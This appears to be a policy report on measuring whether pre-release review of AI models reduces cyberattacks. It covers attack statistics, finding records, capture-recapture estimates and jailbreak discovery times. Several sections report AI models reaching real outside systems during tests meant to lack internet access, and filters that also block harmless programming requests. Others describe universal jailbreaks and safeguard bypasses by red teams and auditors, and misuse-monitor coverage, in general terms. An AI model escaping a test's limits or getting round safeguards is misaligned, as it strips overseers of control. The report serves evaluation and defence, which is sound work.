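A record of years without a major attack cannot distinguish "review worked" from "the threat was small". Both explanations predict 0.1 attacks a year, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 to 1 whether the record covers one quiet year or a hundred. An official who starts with equal confidence in all three explanations ends a quiet decade with 42 per cent on review, 42 per cent on a small threat and 16 per cent on luck. To separate the first two, the official has to estimate the attack rate without review from other evidence, such as a comparison with models that nobody reviewed.

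An attack is stronger evidence than a quiet year. At these rates, each attack halves the odds that review works, and it takes about seven quiet years to restore them. Officials shouldn't abandon a programme after one attack, though, because even if review halves the rate, an attack will still happen about once a decade.

A quiet year is strong evidence against some claims. A forecast of three major attacks a year, regardless of what reviewers did, implies only a 5 per cent chance of a quiet year. The longer history is also a fair reason to start with more confidence that the threat is small. An article in Lawfare points out that predictions of catastrophic cyberattacks are as old as the web, and the catastrophes haven't come. But this history isn't very strong evidence, because for almost all of that time no AI model could carry out most of an attack by itself.

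### How many years a count would take

Suppose that major attacks are more common than in the table, and that review cuts them from two a year to one. An evaluator wants to show this fall using only the number of attacks. By convention, the evaluator accepts a 5 per cent risk of declaring success when nothing has changed (a one-sided 5 per cent test) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80 per cent power).

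One year without a major attack isn't enough to show that the attack rate has fallen. If the average is two attacks a year, there is a 13.5 per cent chance of a year with none, which is well over the 5 per cent limit. Two such years in a row would pass the test, but even if a programme had halved the rate, the chance of seeing them would be only 13.5 per cent.

If the evaluator knows the old rate exactly, a reasonable test takes about nine years. Over nine years the old rate would produce 18 attacks on average and the new rate 9. The evaluator could declare success if there were 11 attacks or fewer. A programme that had halved the rate would pass 80 per cent of the time, and a useless one would pass 5.5 per cent of the time, just over the limit. A standard approximation gives the same answer:

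**Years = (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ [4 × (√old rate − √new rate)²]**

The normal distribution gives 1.645 for the 5 per cent condition and 0.842 for the 80 per cent condition. The formula uses square roots because the square root of a Poisson count varies by about the same amount whatever the average is. With rates of two and one, the formula gives 6.18 ÷ 0.686, or 9.0 years.

But the evaluator has to estimate the old rate from past attacks, and that count also varies by chance. If the periods before and after the change are equal, each has to last about eighteen years, twice as long as if the old rate were known exactly. For a programme that began in 2026, the earlier period would have to start in 2008, when there were no AI-assisted attacks of the relevant kind to count.

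Smaller effects take longer to detect. Even if the old rate were known, detecting a fall from 2 attacks a year to 1.5 would take 43 years, and detecting a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 would take 90. More frequent events are much easier to study, since a fall from 200 a year to 100 would show up in about a month. This is one reason to count near misses as well as disasters, provided that whatever reduces near misses also reduces disasters.

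### Large losses and changing threats

The nine-year figure also assumes that attacks are independent, which they often aren't. A single flaw in a popular product can let intruders into dozens of organisations in the same month. If such clusters give the yearly count twice the variance of a Poisson distribution, the figure rises to about eighteen years.

Counting attacks also ignores their size. Losses from cyberattacks are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous attacks can account for most of the total. In a hypothetical country, ordinary attacks cost $200 million a year, and each year there is also a 2 per cent chance of an attack that costs $50 billion. The expected loss is $1.2 billion a year, of which $1 billion comes from the risk of the large attack. But there is an 82 per cent chance that a given decade passes without a large attack, and recorded losses would then be only $200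 million a year.

A review that only removed the risk of the catastrophe would avert five-sixths of this country's expected loss of $1.2 billion. Yet in roughly four decades out of five, the country's loss figures would be the same as with no review. A review that halved the ordinary attacks would look far more effective in those figures, but it would avert only $100 million of the expected loss.

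The threat will also change over nine years. The National Academies' *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* announces a publication that warns that AI's cyber capabilities are evolving faster than anyone can measure them. Suppose better models would have raised the number of major attacks from two a year to four, but review halves it. The count stays at two, so a before-and-after comparison shows no effect even though review prevents two attacks a year. The comparison can also overstate the effect of review. GAO describes defenders using generative AI to find flaws in their own code. If that alone cut attacks from two a year to one, a review that prevented nothing would appear to have halved them.

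### Deciding which attacks to count

Attackers strike government and private systems thousands of times a day, according to GAO, so whether a year passes without a major attack depends on what counts as major. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) describes a campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which Chinese attackers used the company's coding tool against 30 companies and government agencies. Lawfare reports that in February 2026 activists used Anthropic's model in an attack on Mexico's government and stole more than 150 gigabytes of data. *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), testimony to two House subcommittees, uses three recent incidents to illustrate the country's problems and warns of a "coming storm". An evaluator who sets a threshold in advance, such as $1 billion in losses or a week's closure of several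 hospitals, might still call such a period quiet, but an evaluator who sets it afterwards can choose one that gives either answer.

The evaluator also has to wait for organisations to discover breaches. Egan and Nie note that organisations take eight months on average to identify and contain a data breach. If every breach took exactly eight months to discover, a count on 31 December would include only those from January to April. The delay matters most for theft and spying, since an attack that shuts down a hospital is obvious at once.

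A company can miss incidents even when it searches its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four testing accidents in which its models got into real outside systems, though the tests should have had no internet access. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases, which it disclosed in July. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found the fourth case, from January, among them. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

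Victims often keep quiet as well. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15 per cent of cybercrime to law enforcement. The share is probably higher for major attacks, but if evaluators heard about only half of them, the nine-year test would take eighteen years. A change in the reporting rate is a bigger problem than a steadily low one. If attacks fell from two a year to one while the share reported rose from half to all, evaluators would count one attack a year both before and after, and would miss the improvement.

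### Telling which attacks used AI

Reviewing AI models can reduce only the attacks that use AI, and investigators often can't tell which those are. Egan and Nie say the US government has no systematic way to identify whether an attack depended on new AI capabilities. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence, and several of the experts it consulted said organisations share too little data. Its summary gives two examples of AI-assisted attacks, both from industry reporting, but no total. In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues expect the problem to grow as detection of attacks by AI agents falls behind detection of traditional ones.

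Counting all major attacks would avoid the problem, but it makes the effect of review harder to detect. Suppose there are ten major attacks a year, two of which use AI, and review halves the number that use AI. The total then falls from ten to nine a year. If the old rate is known exactly, the formula gives 59 years to detect that fall, compared with nine years if only AI-assisted attacks are counted.

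Early guesses about what happened and who was responsible can also be wrong. When Australia's first online census crashed in 2016, officials and the public suspected a foreign government. Egan and Nie recount that months of investigation found a poorly built system and an amateur attack. An evaluator who relied on the first week's news would have recorded a major foreign operation.

The best evidence of AI use comes from developers' logs, which record what each customer asked a model to do. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that these logs miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers, and that strict safeguards may push attackers towards such models. This could make review look successful when it isn't. Suppose there are two AI-assisted attacks a year, and both show up in the logs. After review tightens the safeguards, one of the two attackers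 switches to an open model, and investigators never learn that AI was involved. Known AI-assisted attacks fall from two a year to one. After nine years the evaluator would probably have a statistically convincing result, even though the number of attacks had not changed.

### Dividing the credit for low risk

Because the attack record provides so little evidence, an evaluator can examine what is keeping the risk low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It argues separately that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. The company rated the overall risk "low".

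METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, then reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

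Invented numbers show why the source of the low risk matters. Let the chance of serious harm be the chance that a model is capable of it, times the chance that a capable model attempts it, times the chance that safeguards fail to stop it:

| | Capable | Attempts it | Safeguards fail | Chance of harm | Chance of harm without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, weak safeguards | 5% | 50% | 80% | 2% | 2.5% |
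| Capable model, strong safeguards | 50% | 50% | 8% | 2% | 25% |

Both developers face a 2 per cent risk and will probably have the same clean record. The first developer's safeguards reduce its risk by half a percentage point, while the second's reduce it by 23 points. If the first developer's next model is as capable as the second's and its safeguards stay the same, its risk rises from 2 to 20 per cent, an increase that no one could have predicted from a year without harm.

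The METR review concerns models acting on their own, so it illustrates how to divide the credit but is not direct evidence on whether government testing prevents crime. It is also a light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks from AI that automates AI research. This second review also agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July, but it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Low capability may therefore be disappearing, which makes it a poor safeguard to rely on.

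Dividing credit among safeguards for a year without a major attack also requires checking that each one was running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The filters therefore can't explain why those exchanges didn't lead to an attack during those months.

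### A defence that no outcome could refute

People who know about the preparedness paradox can make the opposite mistake and take a quiet year as proof that review worked. When an attack comes, they say that it would have been worse without review, or that the reviewers needed more money. Critics can also interpret either outcome as support for their view, taking a quiet year to mean that the threat was small and an attack to mean that review is useless.

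Under Bayes' rule, an official's confidence that review works can't rise both after a quiet year and after a year with an attack. With the earlier rates of 0.1 and 0.2, an official who starts at 50 per cent confidence should move up to 52.5 per cent after a quiet year and down to 34 per cent after a year with at least one attack. The fall is larger than the rise, but years with attacks are less common, so the two changes balance out on average.

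Forecasts of disaster can have the same fault. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, the former CIA director Michael Hayden calls an attack of unprecedented scale "assured" and adds, "Maybe one year, five years? We just don't know." He may be right, but no single quiet year could count against his forecast. A forecast of a 20 per cent chance each year is more useful because, if it were right, there would be only an 11 per cent chance of ten quiet years in a row.

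Supporters of review can make their claim testable by writing down beforehand what would count against it. If a criminal used a reviewed model for a major attack, through a weakness that the reviewers had reported and the developer had supposedly fixed, that would be strong evidence against the claim that fixes prevent harm.

Evaluators can also look for evidence that helps distinguish "review worked" from "the threat was small". If safeguards are holding back a serious threat, developers' logs should show many people trying and failing to get help with attacks. If the threat is small, few people should be trying. Suppose, with invented figures, that logs full of failed attempts have a 70 per cent chance of appearing under the first explanation and a 20 per cent chance under the second. Finding them would favour the first by 3.5 to 1, whereas even a century without a major attack would favour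 neither. The logs wouldn't show how much the government's testers contributed, because the developer's own safeguards would also produce failed attempts. To assess the testers' contribution, an evaluator needs to know which weaknesses they found and what happened to those weaknesses afterwards.

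## Counting what reviews find

The number of findings per review is the simplest record of what testers contributed. Reviewers can produce it on the day a test ends, whereas getting an answer from the attack record might take nine years. But the count alone doesn't show whether models are getting safer, because several unrelated changes can raise or lower it.

### Why the count rises or falls

The number of findings equals the number of weaknesses in the model multiplied by the share the testers find. Suppose last year's model had 40 weaknesses and the testers found a quarter of them, or 10. This year's model has only 20, but the testers have improved and find three-quarters, or 15. The count has risen from 10 to 15 even though the developer has halved the number of weaknesses.

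Longer testing or looser counting can raise the number of findings. If one technique gets a model to help with five kinds of attack, one reviewer may record a single finding and another may record five. The count also depends on the developer's rules, since testers can only get past a safeguard that exists. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5, but allows it to do some searches for software flaws that Fable 5 refused. A tester who got Fable 5 to do such a search could report a finding, while the same result with Fable 5.1 might be intended behavior.

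Two OpenAI launches in 2026 show how hard real counts are to compare. Four private red teams spent more than a month attacking the safeguards of GPT-5.6, released in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says the company dealt with all their findings before launch but doesn't give the number. Four private teams also tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they found no jailbreaks that met the criteria for a finding.

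Astra's safeguards are probably better. It refused 91.5 per cent of requests on a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI built the set from attacks aimed at its older models, which favours the newer model. The screening criteria also changed. For GPT-5.6, a technique passed the first screening if it produced forbidden output on several examples. For Astra, OpenAI checked how much forbidden behaviour the technique unlocked, and then whether the model was still good at hacking when the technique was used.

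The testers' access also seems to have changed. Those who tested GPT-5.6 could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors for misuse, but OpenAI mentions only feedback on blocking decisions for the Astra teams. OpenAI's own searches, which did have access to internal reasoning and policies, found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, so the private teams' count of zero doesn't mean that nobody found anything. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place for these jailbreaks.

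### What to record for each finding

A count becomes much more useful if reviewers keep a few facts about each finding. The entries here are invented:

| Record | Example entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, with rater and date | High; rated by the reviewers on 3 March | Giving a trivial flaw the same weight as a dangerous one |
| Reproducibility | Worked in 14 of 20 attempts | Counting a fluke |
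| Prior knowledge | Absent from the list the developer lodged on 1 March | Crediting the review with the developer's own discovery |
| Timing | 20 days before release | Crediting pre-release review with later work |
| Repair | Developer changed a filter on 9 March | Assuming that a report led to a change |
| Retest | 0 of 40 attempts worked on 12 March; same result on the released version | Assuming that the change worked |

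Reviewers should record how they counted findings and how many hours they spent, so that readers can tell whether a higher count reflects a worse model or a longer test.

Whether the developer already knew about a flaw is the hardest entry to get right. A finding is incremental only if the developer didn't. Once reviewers report a flaw, the developer may be tempted to say it knew all along, and the reviewers may be tempted to assume it didn't. The developer can avoid this dispute by giving a third party a dated list of known flaws before testing starts. If the government team then reports 20 flaws and 12 are already on that list, a press release could truthfully announce 20 findings, but only 8 would be incremental.

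The other 12 findings still have some value. They show that outsiders can find those flaws, which might persuade the developer to fix them sooner, and they help an evaluator estimate how many flaws both teams missed.

Public accounts rarely show which of a review's findings other testers hadn't made. Before the GPT-5.6 launch, OpenAI received reports from the British institute and the four private teams. In its system card, OpenAI describes the two efforts separately and doesn't say how many of the institute's findings the private testers had also made.

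### The ChatGPT Agent flaws

CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. They are probably the best-known finding by American government testers, but they would not fit easily into such a record.

The first difficulty is that the flaws may have existed before release. CAISI attacked the product after its release, but OpenAI had given the team early access, which it used to learn how the system was built. If the early version already had the flaws, they were escaped flaws, meaning serious weaknesses that were present during review but found only after release. The government team would then have had access to them before launch without finding them, possibly because it hadn't yet begun to attack the product.

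The number of findings is also debatable. Two conventional software flaws looked harmless until CAISI combined them with a known type of attack on AI agents. A reviewer could record two flaws or one working attack, and a reviewer who stopped after the first assessment would have recorded two unimportant flaws.

Published accounts disagree about who initially judged the flaws useless to attackers. OpenAI says it was CAISI, whereas CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the opinion to OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI's version is closer to the events and more likely to be right. A severity entry with the assessor's name and a date would have settled this, and a later entry would have shown how the rating changed.

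CAISI's attack worked about half the time, so a retest after a repair needs several attempts. If the repair had no effect, five attempts in a row would all fail only 3 per cent of the time, so five failures would be strong evidence that the success rate had fallen. But if the repair cut the success rate to 10 per cent, five attempts would still all fail 59 per cent of the time. Testers would need 29 attempts to bring the chance of missing the remaining weakness below 5 per cent. OpenAI's account reports the quick repair but doesn't mention a retest by CAISI.

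### Repairs without a retest

In testing for GPT-5.5's April 2026 launch, the British institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company then updated its safeguards several times. But the version it gave the institute to check had a configuration problem, so the testers couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked.

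The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says the problem was in the deployed version. That would be more worrying, because the public would have been using the faulty version. The system card is the more direct source, and it refers only to "the version provided".

An accurate record would list this finding as repaired but unconfirmed. The failed check isn't evidence that the repair failed. OpenAI reports that the final launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its outside red-team campaigns, which is some reason to think the safeguards had improved. But those results don't show whether the institute's technique still worked.

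Evaluators can use three rates to keep these cases apart. The repair rate is the share of findings that the developer has tried to fix, and the retest rate is the share of those fixes that someone other than the developer has checked. The hold rate is the share of checked fixes that worked. Suppose a review produces 20 findings, the developer repairs 16, outside testers check 12 of the repairs, and 9 hold:

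| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | 16 ÷ 20 | 80% |
| Retest rate | 12 ÷ 16 | 75% |
| Hold rate | 9 ÷ 12 | 75% |
| Findings confirmed closed | 9 ÷ 20 | 45% |

The developer could announce that it had repaired 80 per cent of the findings when only 45 per cent have confirmed repairs. If all four unchecked repairs worked, the true figure would be 65 per cent. The government published one finding in the GPT-5.5 case, for which the repair rate is 100 per cent and the confirmed share is zero.

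Even a confirmed repair may close only one version of a weakness. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 produced an attack that initially succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI added safeguards, the figure fell to zero, but that result applies only to this attack. The repair was still worthwhile, because an attacker who got past the safeguards would have had nearly all of the model's ability. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6 per cent normally.

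The British institute's work on the same model suggests that new versions of a jailbreak are easy to find. It tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, although OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block every jailbreak the institute had reported, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones. A developer can therefore have a repair rate close to 100 per cent while the broader weakness remains, so the record should include the family each finding belongs to and whether the retest covered variations.

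OpenAI reran earlier jailbreaks on Astra, along with systematic variations of them, and reports that none produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this retesting as a way to make sure that jailbreaks from earlier periods "remain covered". Not every developer does this. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A reviewer should record that as a repeat of an old finding, because counting it as new would make the testers look more inventive than they were and hide the developer's failure to fix the problem.

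Repairs can also block legitimate requests. After the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A developer could get a perfect hold rate by refusing every question about security, but that would also deprive defenders of the model's help. Retests should therefore include legitimate requests.

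### Severity depends on the date and the rater

The severity scale that Anthropic drafted after the June dispute has five levels, from CJS-0 for a jailbreak of no practical importance to CJS-4 for a critical one. Raters score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many kinds of task it works on. They also score how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily an attacker could learn about it. The total determines a provisional level, which raters may raise but not lower.

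Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each level were five times as serious, a figure invented for illustration, one critical finding would be as serious as 125 low ones. A review with 12 low findings would then have uncovered less than a tenth as much danger as a review with one critical finding, even though its count would be 12 times as high.

A finding's severity can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero. A record that gives only the current rating would make old reviews look less useful than they were.

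Who rates the severity of a finding matters just as much. The bypass behind the June directive became known within three days of Fable 5's release. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Every other model that Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and the company classed the bypass as minor. By that rating, pre-release testing had missed nothing serious. The government restricted two models, which implies that it considered the bypass serious, at least at first.

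Reporting findings by type, along with the effort behind them, avoids some of these problems. The trade publication SC Media relays the results of a public bug bounty, in which outsiders looked for weaknesses in Fable 5 in return for rewards. Participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks and no universal ones. Reporting only the total of two would have left out the more important result, that neither was universal.

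### Estimating what both teams missed

Even a perfect record of findings leaves out the flaws that nobody found. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and check what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers have borrowed this method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate how many flaws remain after several people inspect the same program.

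In the invented example, the developer finds 30 flaws, the government finds 20, and 12 are in common. The government has rediscovered 12 of the developer's 30, or 40 per cent. If it finds 40 per cent of all flaws, its 20 findings imply a total of 50:

**Estimated total = developer's findings × government's findings ÷ findings in common = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50**

Together the teams have found 38 different flaws (30 + 20 − 12), so an estimated 12 remain. Chance makes this estimate imprecise. By a standard approximation, the total could be anywhere from 38 to about 61, so between 0 and about 23 flaws could remain.

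The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is almost never true. Suppose the model really has 100 flaws, of which 20 are easy and 80 are hard. The developer finds 90 per cent of the easy ones and 15 per cent of the hard ones, and the government finds 60 and 10 per cent. On average, the results would be:

| | Flaws present | Developer finds | Government finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
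| Easy | 20 | 18 | 12 | 10.8 |
| Hard | 80 | 12 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

These totals match those in the first example, so the formula again gives 50, half the true number. Most of the overlap is easy flaws. The government found only 20 of the 100 flaws, but it seems to have found 40 per cent of them because it found 40 per cent of those the developer found. The evaluator would expect 12 flaws to remain undiscovered, when 62 do.

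Studies of software inspection have found the same bias. Lionel Briand and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000), compared capture-recapture estimates with the known number of defects in real inspections. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. It works better with more inspectors, so comparing one developer with one government team is about the weakest form of the method. Including the private red teams would help if they also worked separately.

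Teams that share tools or advice also tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. Repairs between tests make it too high. If the developer fixes 6 of the 12 shared flaws before the government team starts testing, the government team finds only 14 flaws, of which 6 are on the developer's list. The estimate becomes 30 × 14 ÷ 6, or 70, although the model began with the same flaws. Both teams therefore need to test the same frozen version. The British institute's work on GPT-5.6 would be unsuitable because OpenAI changed the safeguards from round to round.

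Someone must also decide when two findings are the same. In the original example, a strict judge who accepted only 8 matches would get an estimate of 75, while a lenient one who accepted 15 would get 40. Matching is manageable for software flaws, which engineers can trace to particular lines of code. Jailbreaks are much harder to match, because a small change in wording may or may not make a new one. There may also be no fixed number of jailbreaks to estimate, and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. Evaluators would do better to count families of jailbreaks and settle the rules for grouping them before the test.

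Finally, the method needs enough findings to give a stable estimate. If the developer finds three flaws and the government finds two, one match gives an estimated total of six and two matches give three. With no matches, the formula divides by zero. Companies that have described government findings in any detail have described only one or two at a time, so nobody can use them to estimate how many flaws remain in a current model.

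### Flaws that escape

The escape rate is the share of known serious flaws that testing missed before release:

**Escape rate = flaws found after release ÷ (flaws found before release + flaws found after release)**

Suppose all the flaws in the example are serious, and 12 more surface within 90 days of release. The developer and the government together caught 38 of 50, or 76 per cent, so the escape rate is 24 per cent. The developer alone would have caught 30, or 60 per cent, so the government review's 8 incremental findings raised the share caught before release by 16 percentage points. Crediting the review with the full 76 per cent would count the developer's work as the government's.

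An escape rate also tests the earlier capture-recapture estimate, which predicted 12 remaining flaws. Twelve have appeared since release, but this match is limited evidence for the estimate, because people will find more of any remaining flaws the longer they look. If the model had 100 flaws, 62 would have escaped both teams, only 12 of those would have surfaced so far, and the review would have caught 38 per cent. An evaluator should fix the period for counting flaws in advance and use the same one for every model, because people have had less time to find flaws in a model released last month than in one released last year.

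The rate also depends on who looks for flaws after release. If only 4 of the 12 later flaws had come to light, the share caught before release would have appeared to be 38 of 42, or 90 per cent. A developer that pays outsiders to find flaws can therefore appear to have worse pre-release testing than one that discourages outsiders from looking. Anthropic started a programme to receive reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks when it restored the model, which is good practice and likely to raise the number of known escapes.

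Research on bug bounties gives another reason to doubt that a low count means few flaws. Thomas Maillart and colleagues, in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls quickly. Researchers then have strong reasons to move to new programmes, where easy discoveries remain. Reports about an AI model may stop because a newer one has come out, even though many of the older model's harder flaws remain. The count may also miss the most important flaws, because criminals who find a jailbreak have no reason to report it.

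A weakness found after release counts as an escape only if the version reviewers tested already had it. If reviewers test a model in March and an update in May introduces a flaw, they didn't miss it. Reviewers can check by keeping the tested version and trying the technique that exposed the weakness on it.

In November 2026, GAO reported that its investigators had bypassed the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). These results could add four flaws to the escape count, or one if the same technique worked on all four platforms. A model adds none if it had no pre-release review or if its plans would have been useless to an attacker. Auditors could make such results far more useful to evaluators by recording the exact model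 versions and having a specialist rate the plans.

### How much weight to give the count

Findings are easy to count because testers already report them to developers, who already track their repairs. The figures are available before a model goes on sale, when officials can still ask for another repair or a retest. Inspectors can also audit these figures, but they have no comparable way to check an official's claim to have prevented an attack. An inspector with the right clearance could choose ten findings at random, rerun them and compare the dates in the government's files with the developer's, without revealing any attack method to the public.

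The objection to counting findings is that the count measures activity. A team could document a hundred real flaws that no criminal would ever have used, without preventing any harm. Reviewers who know their budget depends on the count may report one weakness as several. The count also falls when developers take more care before a test.

This objection rules out the raw count as a measure of success, but it is weaker against using the records behind the count. Of the government's 20 findings, only 8 were new to the developer. If 4 of those 8 were serious, judged by what an attacker could already do with other tools, and outside retests confirmed that 3 of the 4 had been repaired, there would be good evidence that the review closed 3 serious weaknesses the developer had missed.

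The earlier formula for averted loss gives $100 million for all 20 findings and $15 million for 3, using the same invented figures for exploitation, substitutes and loss per attack. Even the lower figure assumes that nobody else would have reported the 3 flaws before an attacker used them.

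## Reading red-team discovery rates

A red team that finds three serious flaws in an afternoon has probably tested a less secure model than a team that needs a month to find three, but their flaw counts would be the same. Reviewers can account for effort by reporting the attack success rate (the share of attempts that get past the safeguards) or the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The value of a clean result depends on how likely the testers were to find a flaw if the model had one.

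### Attack success rates

Attack success rates are hard to compare because testers choose what counts as an attempt. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests five times each and gets 20 harmful answers, which come from just 10 of the requests. The success rate is 4 per cent if each answer counts as an attempt, but 10 per cent if each request does. The higher figure is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve, because the attacker can repeat a request.

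In its 2023 report on the model Claude 2, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had collected five responses to each prompt, but Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response. Kaur (2026) describes this case in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which reviewed nine such reports from AI developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact number of harmful results and an exact number of tries.

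The rate also depends on which safeguards the testers attack. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, so 41 per cent got past the model's own training. In normal use, separate monitors scan conversations and block dangerous ones. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult test, these monitors caught 80.6 per cent of high-risk cyber cases. If the two sets of cases were alike and the two safeguards failed independently, about 8 per cent of attacks would get past both (0.41 × 0.194). But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitors. If every request that got past the monitors also got past the model, the figure would be 19 per cent.

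Even the wording of the testers' instructions affects the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took five instruction sheets from real exercises, including one by the British institute. They had a language model rewrite each sheet for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker then wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The attacker, its method and the judge stayed the same.

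Instructions that named a broad danger or a very specific one produced more successful attacks than those in between. Short and long instructions did better than medium ones, and instructions with examples did better than those without. Instructions that defined the harm had a lower success rate. The instructions concerned physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy, so the size of these effects may differ for hacking. Length, examples and definitions varied mainly between the five original sheets, so their separate effects are less certain than the effect of detail.

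If a government team adds examples to its instructions between two reviews, it could report a higher success rate for the second model even if that model is no more vulnerable than the first. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results. If publishing them would help attackers, reviewers could at least use the same instructions for both models.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

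The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. If every model fails, the fact of failure can't show which model is safer. The time to failure can, and the institute has published several results of this kind:

| Model | Type of misuse | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
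| Later of the two, released six months afterwards | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours; at least one in every round |

The UK government called the rise from ten minutes to seven hours a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The institute itself was more cautious, reporting much less progress on some other models and kinds of misuse and describing biological misuse as one of the most heavily defended areas.

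The 40-fold figure also rests on a single discovery time for each model. If jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, one time can be far from the average by chance, and the 95 per cent interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600. The techniques the testers needed are better evidence of improvement. They broke the earlier model with a technique that was already public but had to invent a new one for the later model, apparently because its developer had blocked the easiest attacks.

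The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 is for hacking, and the institute has often found it much easier to get harmful answers outside biology, so the figure doesn't mean that safeguards got worse after 2025. To measure progress on cyber safeguards, an evaluator would need discovery times for two models from testers with similar skills, access and instructions.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's higher refusal rate cannot be converted into hours.

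Expert hours also become a less complete measure of effort as machines do more of the searching. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A report of "six expert hours" should therefore include the computing time and list the expert's starting tools.

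### What a longer search means for real attackers

A jailbreak that takes longer to find demands more time and effort from someone who has to find it alone. Most criminals would probably need longer than the AI Security Institute's experts, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. When testing GPT-5.6, the institute's testers also had help that criminals lack, including the exact wording of the monitor's policies and immediate notice of which messages the filters had flagged.

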